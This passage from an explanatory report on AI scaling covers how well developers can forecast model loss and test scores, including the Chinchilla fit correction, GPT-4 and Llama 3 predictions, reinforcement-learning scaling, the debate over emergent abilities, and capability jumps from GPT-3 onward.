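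| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Distance above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.053, or 2.7 percent, which raises the average probability of the right token from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining loss above E, so the second lowers the loss by 0.035 and the third by 0.023. A developer that spends ten times as much on a model therefore gets a very small reduction in loss, the quantity it can predict best.

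For GPT-3, the formula gives a penalty of 0.059 for limited size and 0.132 for limited text, so the model was too large for the amount of text it processed. The comparison is rough because the formula's constants depend on the dataset and on how the developer splits text into tokens. For the same reason, outsiders can't compare the losses of two companies' models directly.

### How a good fit can mislead

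DeepMind's original constants were 1.6934 for E, 406.4 and 410.7 for A and B, and 0.3392 and 0.2849 for the exponents. Within the range of the experiments, the correction hardly matters. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the original constants give a loss of 2.531 and the corrected ones 2.530. For Chinchilla, which has more than four times as many parameters as the largest models in the experiments, the original constants give 1.921 and the corrected ones 1.974, a difference as large as the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute.

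The error also affected the recommended balance between model size and training data. At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had used 20, which is consistent with two other methods in the same paper and with the corrected fit.

DeepMind's fitting software had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the software stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues had noticed that the reported uncertainty was implausibly small. DeepMind gave a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the rate at which the best model size grows with compute. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably made fewer than 500. The main text of the paper also rounded the exponent 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the penalty for limited text about 13 percent too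 large.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its practical advice still held. It also summarizes two attempts to explain why Kaplan and colleagues had recommended training much larger models on less text. One attributed most of the disagreement to their leaving some parameters out of the count. The other attributed the disagreement to how they counted the computation in the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and a failure to retune the training settings at each scale.

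Researchers can test extrapolation directly by leaving the largest models out of the fit and then predicting their results. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) did this with the recovered Chinchilla data, fitting 221 runs of up to 4 billion parameters and predicting the larger ones. A trimmed version of the usual power law was off by 1.34 percent on average, and a more flexible curve by 0.79 percent. The larger error is half the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula did worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted models grew.

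A curve fitted to badly tuned small models can predict a larger model's performance poorly. Every training run depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A developer that tunes its small models carelessly may therefore mistake the effect of bad settings for an effect of scale.

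### GPT-4's predictions

OpenAI used a simpler formula to predict GPT-4's loss, with total compute C in place of parameters and tokens:

L = aC^b + c

Here c is the floor, like E in the Chinchilla formula, and b is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. Fitting this formula requires only the best model at each level of compute, while fitting the Chinchilla formula requires well-tuned models at many combinations of size and data, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) explains.

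OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is right, the largest used no more than about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the same order of magnitude as GPT-2. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any of the run's results, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate. Its chart shows GPT-4 on the fitted line, but it gives compute only relative to GPT-4's and omits the curve's constants, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

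The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that solve it. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) falls roughly as a power of compute, and fitted this relation to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one it charted, and almost as good for the other five, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

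Predicting the pass rate on programming problems is a stronger result than predicting loss, because the pass rate measures something users care about. But the method only works if every small model solves every problem at least occasionally, because a pass rate that stays at zero gives no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI therefore had to leave out the hardest problems, which are the ones a much larger model could be the first to solve.

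OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse on this task than smaller ones. GPT-4 did much better, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Since then, an open project called Marin has published loss forecasts before the results were known, so that others can check them. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the project's forecast for a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens was within 0.2 percent of the final loss. The run took 10²³ FLOP, 300 times as much as the project used to make the forecast. At that scale, the corrected Chinchilla curve falls by about 3.6 percent for ten times the compute, so an error of 0.2 percent is small compared with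 the effect of a tenfold increase. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes a second case, a mixture-of-experts model that finished with a lower loss than the 2.252 the team had predicted. Both runs are large for an open project, but each used about a five-thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

### From loss to test scores

Meta wanted to know how well its largest Llama 3 model would answer questions, as well as how well it would predict text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company first chose the model's size. Meta set several compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters across them, using different sizes at each budget. At a fixed budget, a larger model is trained on less text. Plotting loss against size gives a U-shaped curve for each budget, and the lowest point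 on the curve shows the best size.

Meta then fitted a power law to the best number of tokens at each budget and extended it to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The published constants instead give about 10 trillion tokens, and rounding explains only part of the gap. The U-shaped curves become flatter as the budget grows, so a moderate mistake in the split between size and data has little effect on performance. Meta chose 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens.

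To predict test scores, Meta worked in two steps:

1. It measured each small model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark, and fitted a linear relation between this loss and training compute.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve from the loss on the answers to *accuracy*, the share of questions the model gets right.

Predicting loss first helps because a small model's accuracy can stay at the level of guessing while the probability it gives to the right answer is already rising. Accuracy can therefore jump while loss falls smoothly. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies as the reason such scores are hard to predict.

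Meta reported the result for ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The forecast only slightly underestimated the performance of the large model, which had 3,800 times the compute of the largest model in the first step. Forecasting was somewhat easier than that ratio suggests, because the second step also used accuracy data from Meta's older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The test was also easy by then. The finished 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 94.8 percent and the 405-billion one 96.9 percent, which leaves little room for a large error.

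A broader check gave a much less favorable result. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had compared models' pretraining loss with their test scores. On 18 tasks, or 39 percent, scores followed a simple curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied too noisily to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

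Results also depended on the experimental setup. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of these showed different trends there. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. In another comparison, Lourie and colleagues changed only the text on which they measured the loss, from web pages to computer code, and this reversed which of two training datasets appeared better for answering questions in conversation.

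The original researchers relied on only 17 of the 46 tasks, because on the rest their models were not clearly better than chance. Larger models would have clearly beaten chance on more of them, so the 39 percent is not a failure rate for large developers' forecasts. But developers face the same difficulty at every scale, since the tasks they most want to forecast are those their existing models can't yet do.

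*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a possible way to forecast accuracy on tests where small models score zero. Its method gives those models part of the solution, which raises their scores above zero, and fits accuracy against both compute and the amount of help. Setting the help to zero then gives a forecast for the original test. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network trained on the histories of public models. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 2.04 percent on average, but the network needs a run's early scores to predict later ones, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start the run.

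### Reinforcement learning

All of these forecasts start from pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent law for the reinforcement learning stage. They used an S-shaped curve, partly because a pass rate can't exceed 100 percent:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

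The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. For their best method the steepness was about 2, which means the model makes 80 percent of its gain by twice the midpoint, 90 percent by three times and 99 percent by ten times. Beyond that point, more training of the same kind adds almost nothing, whereas each tenfold increase in pretraining compute still cuts the remaining distance to the floor by a third.

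The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve math problems. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. In the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and predicted performance over the next 50,000, and the results followed the prediction closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict performance up to 45,000. Based on three repeats of the same training run, the uncertainty in the ceiling was about 0.02.

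Different methods had different ceilings. Doing one part of the calculation in a more precise number format raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer that picks a method after a brief comparison may choose the worse one. The ceiling was also higher for larger models and for models allowed to write longer answers. The larger mixture-of-experts model beat the smaller model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

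These forecasts reach two or three times beyond the fitted data, compared with 10,000 times for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. Developers have scaled up by much more than two or three times between models. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Their own longest run used at most about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, even assuming the chips ran at full 16-bit speed, which is less than a five-hundredth of Grok 4's estimated total.

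Finding the ceiling may be harder outside such a study. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the curve usually levels off only late in training, beyond the point that most developers with limited compute can reach. A straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, fits the earlier part equally well. Extrapolation with either curve was reliable to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less reliable in coding and planning. As with the two sets of Chinchilla constants, the curves agree where there is data and separate further out, so a developer that stops before the curve levels off can't tell how much a tenfold increase would add.

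### Reading a run in progress

Developers can also forecast the rest of a training run once part of it is complete. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can do this. They collected 682 public training runs from pretraining, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They gave each of 11 language models the first fifth of a run's curve, its settings, a description and some of its code, and asked for predictions of eight later points. They compared the models' predictions with those of eight other methods, including software that extends a curve without any information about the experiment.

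The score measures how much a forecast improves on repeating the last value. A perfect forecast scores 1, and repeating the last value scores 0.

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting software |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning loss | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning reward | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs uploaded by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The language models were hardly better than ordinary curve fitting on smooth loss curves. They had a clear advantage on reinforcement learning, where the curves are noisy, and about a third of that advantage came from the description and code. Every method did much worse on the public's runs, mainly because people had recorded them less often.

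No method gave reliable warning of failure. With 2 percent of the planned training left before a run failed, the best language models rated that run as riskier than a healthy one about three times in four. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41 percent of the failures. This excludes one monitor that relied on the same signal the researchers had used to define many of the failures.

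The language models were better at judging planned changes. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 versions of a small model, half of them with a code change that took effect after the portion of training shown to the forecasters. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46 percent of pairs. In a separate test, showing GPT-5.6 Sol three similar past runs cut its error on loss curves by 39 percent. A large developer may be able to forecast better than these results suggest because it has far more past runs to draw on than the public does. However, none of these results come from a frontier training run.

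### Before the run and after it

Before a tenfold increase in scale, a developer can predict the large model's final loss to within about 1 percent, provided it tunes its small models well and trains the large one in the same way. It can also choose a sensible model size and predict scores on some tests that its smaller models already partly pass. The final forecast takes little compute, far less than finding a method worth scaling up. Ten runs at the largest compute budget Meta used for its small models would have taken about a quarter of one percent of its large model's compute.

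Developers are much less able to predict how a larger model will perform on difficult tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tested earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming, the kind of test on which developers now compete. OpenAI may have predicted Orion's loss correctly but learned that its programming was disappointing only once the model was finished. Forecasts from pretraining also omit what a long reinforcement learning stage will add, and developers can't be sure in advance that the training run will finish without a serious fault.

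*DataDecide* (2025) points out that developers usually test their forecasting methods by training one large model with the design they chose. They don't train a second one with the design they rejected, because it would cost as much as the first. If the model matches the forecast, that confirms the prediction for the chosen design, but the developer still doesn't know whether the rejected design would have produced a better model for the same money.

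## Can an ability appear suddenly as models grow?

A developer's forecasts fail most often on tasks that its small models can't do at all. Some researchers think this is because certain abilities are missing from small models and appear suddenly in large ones. Jason Wei, then at Google, and his co-authors made the idea well known in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. Scores for such an ability stay near the level of guessing over a wide range of scale, then climb well above it.

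Arithmetic is a clear example of an ability that appeared suddenly. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, includes problems in three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, Google's family of dialogue models, it rose at about 10²³ FLOP. Only the full GPT-3, trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, could add and subtract numbers with four or five digits.

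Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it helped only large models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps improved answers to math problems only for models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less worse at unfamiliar tasks, but made a model trained with 10²³ FLOP better at them.

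The same ability can appear at different scales in different models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did little better than guessing, while the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did clearly better, although it was smaller than both and took less compute to train. Better training data may explain the difference.

People who call an ability emergent may be making any of three claims:

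- **The score jumps.** A benchmark result stays flat and then rises steeply between one model size and the next.
- **The underlying skill jumps.** The model itself changes abruptly, whatever test is used.
- **Nobody predicted it.** Forecasters who had only the smaller models did not see the improvement coming.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, water boils abruptly but at a temperature known in advance, and a skill that improves steadily can still surprise people who weren't measuring it.

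### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the way researchers score a test can produce a jump in the score while the skill improves smoothly. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the test gives credit only when the whole answer is right, and errors are independent, then

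score ≈ *p*^*L*

The table applies this to an answer of 20 tokens.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Between 0.5 and 0.8, the model gets much better at the task, but the score hardly moves. Between 0.8 and 0.95, the average number of errors falls by only three, but the score rises from 1 to 36 percent. Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledged, but the curve looks much like the published charts of emergent abilities.

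In ordinary testing, small test sets and a shortage of large models to plot make the rise look sharper. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.7 gets about one answer in 1,250 completely right, so it will usually score exactly zero on a test with 200 questions. When the paper appeared, OpenAI offered outsiders GPT-3 in four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A score could rise gradually over that range and still look like a jump.

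Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on those four models, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, and found that the models improved steadily with size. When they generated many more test problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

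They also examined published results from BIG-Bench. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible jumps. In a list that Wei had labeled by hand, more than 92 percent of the claimed cases came from two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct answer. The other, used for multiple-choice questions, gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the jumps mostly fail to appear in the other scores. Without that comparison, the 92 percent would be hard to interpret, because these two metrics would produce most of the jumps anyway if most tests used them.

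On multiple-choice questions, the credit changes from zero to one when the right option becomes the most probable, however gradually its probability rises. The jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared when Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored its answers with the Brier score, which changes gradually because it is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the true outcome.

In a final test, Schaeffer and his colleagues created jumps on purpose. They trained image classifiers that improved steadily with size, then gave credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly. Under this metric, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. A metric can therefore produce a jump without any abrupt change in the model, though some jumps in language models could still have another cause. The researchers write that their paper does not rule out emergent abilities. Schaeffer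 was less cautious when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage exists only "because of the programmers' choice of metric".

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was improving even while their scores stayed near chance. But they argued that this improvement did not explain why the scores rose when they did, or let anyone calculate the scale at which they would rise.

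### When all-or-nothing is the right test

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical and policy questions, the result of interest may itself be all or nothing. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank transfer with only four of its five digits right is unacceptable. For someone who needs the finished result, the model in the table becomes useful quite suddenly, even though its skill improved steadily.

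The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* studies how long a task models can carry out, and makes the case that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen it. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p* and can't repair a mistake, the length of task it finishes half the time is

number of steps = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p* ≈ 0.69 ÷ (1 − *p*)

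| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Halving a model's error rate per step doubles the length of the tasks it can finish. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 percent has this effect, though the improvement would look trivial on a benchmark of single steps. This is one way a large increase in training compute could be worth its cost even though it reduces the loss only slightly. If a tenfold increase cut the error rate per step by a third, the model could finish tasks 50 percent longer.

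*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses an artificial task to isolate how well a model carries out the steps. The formula simplifies real work. A model that checks its results and corrects mistakes can go much further than the table implies, while one that builds on its own errors will fail sooner. Steps also differ in difficulty, and a single step that the model can't do will stop it, however high its average accuracy. Still, the calculation gives a reason to expect success on long tasks to rise steeply even if the model itself doesn't change suddenly.

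### Abilities that start below a certain loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that some jumps remain under gradual metrics, which is evidence that scoring does not cause every jump. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size or compute. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 benchmarks, whether they had reached it with more parameters or more text.

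On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart; GSM8K, a set of math word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Twenty-eight smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to the level of random guessing on all four.

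Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two gradual metrics. The average probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve earlier, but this was misleading. A model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 25 percent gets a Brier score of

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

where lower is better. A model that guesses confidently does worse than this. Before the threshold, the models only improved toward 0.75, which means they were learning to spread their guesses evenly and not to answer the questions. A smooth curve can therefore hide a late start, just as a harsh metric can exaggerate one.

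This is good evidence that some abilities begin only after a model has become fairly good at predicting text. It is weaker evidence for a jump, because the scores climbed gradually once they began to rise. Du and his co-authors did not rescore the math problems with gradual metrics, so exact-match scoring may still explain the flat part of those curves. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens. They also warned that larger models may have no further thresholds.

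It is also unclear which ability appears at the threshold on MMLU. A model needs the knowledge to answer, but it also has to understand that it should reply with the letter of an option. Some researchers attribute the sudden rise to learning this format. Du and his co-authors have some evidence against this explanation, because their models improved from the beginning on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. They suspect that MMLU scores rise later because the test is harder.

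### Predicting the start by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to make weak models show some progress on tasks where they score at chance. They found it in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned a model on examples of a task, its score began to rise at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in a weaker model. More examples moved the starting point further. They used this to make forecasts in four steps:

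1. They took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in pretraining, none of which did meaningfully better than chance on the chosen task.
2. They fine-tuned each version on different numbers of examples.
3. They fitted a curve to the loss at which the score starts to rise: *E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*, where *D* is the number of examples and *k*, *a* and *C* are fitted constants.
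4. They extended the curve back to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt, which gave the predicted starting point without fine-tuning.

They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment. On all four, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. That is a wide margin, because under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute from 6 × 10²² FLOP lowers the loss by only about 0.08. The formula comes from different data, and many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1, but a prediction that was off by nearly 0.1 could be badly wrong about compute.

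The method also gives limited warning. On MMLU and GSM8K, the earliest successful forecasts used models with about a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. On the other two tests, they needed about half. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's programming performance across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only on problems that its small models sometimes solved.

Snell and his co-authors also made a forecast they couldn't check. Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved the problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16 percent. They predicted that the score would have begun to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta had continued to scale up on the same data.

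These results don't show what happens inside the model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) takes them to show that small models already have abilities they can't use until they are fine-tuned. Snell and his co-authors were less sure, because fine-tuning might either bring out a hidden skill or help the model learn one faster. Like Du and his co-authors, they found that improvement on MMLU still starts late when measured with a gradual metric, and they found the same on CommonsenseQA.

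### Luck in the training run

Researchers usually train one model at each size and draw a line through the results, which hides the role of chance. A number called the *seed* determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many models that differed only in their seeds. On some tasks, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned the task and those that had not, with few in between.

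In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 networks at each size, each with a different random seed. As the networks grew, the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, although the share of networks that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden breakthrough or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

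To check whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups, the researchers replaced it with the loss on the worst token of each answer, which changes gradually, and the groups remained. No network below a certain size succeeded, but some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did. So the size at which an ability shows up on a typical chart may be much larger than the size the ability requires.

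Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so the researchers used a substitute. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset part of the last layers to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two groups. Some scored near zero because the model failed to produce a valid choice, and the others scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. The model with 1.5 billion parameters always scored at roughly the level of guessing or better. The difference between failure and success here was mostly whether the model answered in the right format, and resetting a few layers is a much smaller change than training from scratch. The experiment supports the idea that chance matters in real language models but doesn't show how much it matters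 at the frontier.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. The study used Pythia, a family of public models with many saved versions from each training run. It covered five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times with different random seeds. In one task, the model had to recognize a repeating sequence and continue it. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned this, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the time varied randomly from run to run.

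Within a training run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Probability can change gradually, so the scoring method can't explain the jump. The model's *attention heads*, the parts that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, changed at the same time. The relevant heads had spread their attention almost evenly, but afterward some focused on the previous token and others on the token to be copied.

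To test whether the change in attention patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues copied the later patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the version saved just before the jump. The copied patterns alone recovered most of the improvement. They saw similar behavior in tasks such as completing a pattern and identifying which person in a sentence receives an action. In a separate artificial task, steering a network toward the correct attention pattern from the start let it learn smoothly and almost immediately.

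This is the best evidence here that a skill itself can jump. But the jump occurs over time in a single training run, on narrow tasks, in models thousands of times smaller than today's largest. A large model learns many such skills at different times, so a benchmark that depends on hundreds of them could still improve smoothly.

### Which of the three claims holds up

Test scores do jump as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested, but the serious dispute is about its cause. Exact-match and multiple-choice scoring, short tests and wide gaps between model sizes probably account for much of the suddenness.

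The claim that skills jump as models grow is mostly unproven. Arithmetic skill, the best-known example, improved gradually. Performance on MMLU started improving late, but then rose gradually. In the experiments with many random seeds, individual runs acquired a skill abruptly, but the chance of acquiring it mostly rose gradually with model size. A developer that trains only one very large model still sees this as a jump, and may not know whether a second run would have turned out the same way.

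Forecasters failed to predict many of these improvements. A flat score can easily be misleading. For example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times the compute. Forecasting methods were partly at fault, since fine-tuning can now reveal some abilities before they appear. So far, it works at most about a fourfold increase in scale ahead, which is less than a single tenfold scale-up, and only for tasks that someone has already thought to test. Before a tenfold increase, a developer therefore can't conclude from its current models' failure at a task that the next one will fail too.

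## What did the large steps from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra change?

A much larger model can let people do something new even if it arrives about when earlier progress suggested it would. Forecasters distinguish a jump from a trend by asking how many months of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. This doesn't establish whether scale caused the jump, which has become harder to determine with each generation.

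### GPT-3 and GPT-4

Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model on thousands of examples to make it answer questions or translate. With GPT-3, a user could put a few examples in the prompt, and the model continued the pattern with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with several. This was a qualitative change for users, because people who could not train a model could now use one for many tasks. However, GPT-2 could already do some tasks without fine-tuning, and examples in the prompt helped larger models more than smaller ones.

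Forecasters disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity. It had ten times as many parameters as the previous largest model, a 17-billion-parameter model that Microsoft had announced three months earlier, in February 2020. Those who doubted it was a discontinuity said that OpenAI had extended a known scaling law that still held. They thought any jump was in OpenAI's willingness to spend, which outsiders can foresee more easily than a technical breakthrough. Someone on the other side replied, correctly in principle, that a model can follow the scaling law for text prediction and still improve abruptly at reasoning or writing code, but agreed that GPT-3 probably had not done so. Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months early also mostly reflects the timing of the investment.

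Scale explains more of GPT-3's improvement than of any later model's. OpenAI kept GPT-2's basic design and trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text, so readers could see the effect of size with almost nothing else changed.

GPT-4 became famous for its exam results. OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in around the bottom 10 percent. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, up from 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. Progress was uneven, as both models got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English language and ranked in the bottom 5 percent in competitive programming.

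OpenAI also checked whether later training had produced the exam skills. Across multiple-choice exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent after pretraining alone and 74.0 percent after further training on human feedback, so nearly all of the skill came from pretraining. It's unclear how much came from scale, because OpenAI didn't disclose its changes to the data and design. Rivals took a long time to catch up. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the institute's index of model ability for a record length of time.

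### Faster progress without larger models

That index, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, 150. Epoch AI relates a model's ability to its score on each benchmark with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and steepness *s*. Software looks for the values that best match all the known results at once. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, so the index can compare models released years apart, provided enough models in between were tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones.

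Epoch AI found that the record score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterward. A later analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. In Epoch AI's figures, the record has risen by 14 points a year since then, but the record among models without reasoning has risen by only 6.

Total training compute can't explain this acceleration, because most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute for much of the period. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning before each answer are likelier causes. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with both, though the April date falls five months before the first reasoning models came out. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain, so the estimate of the earlier rate may be wrong.

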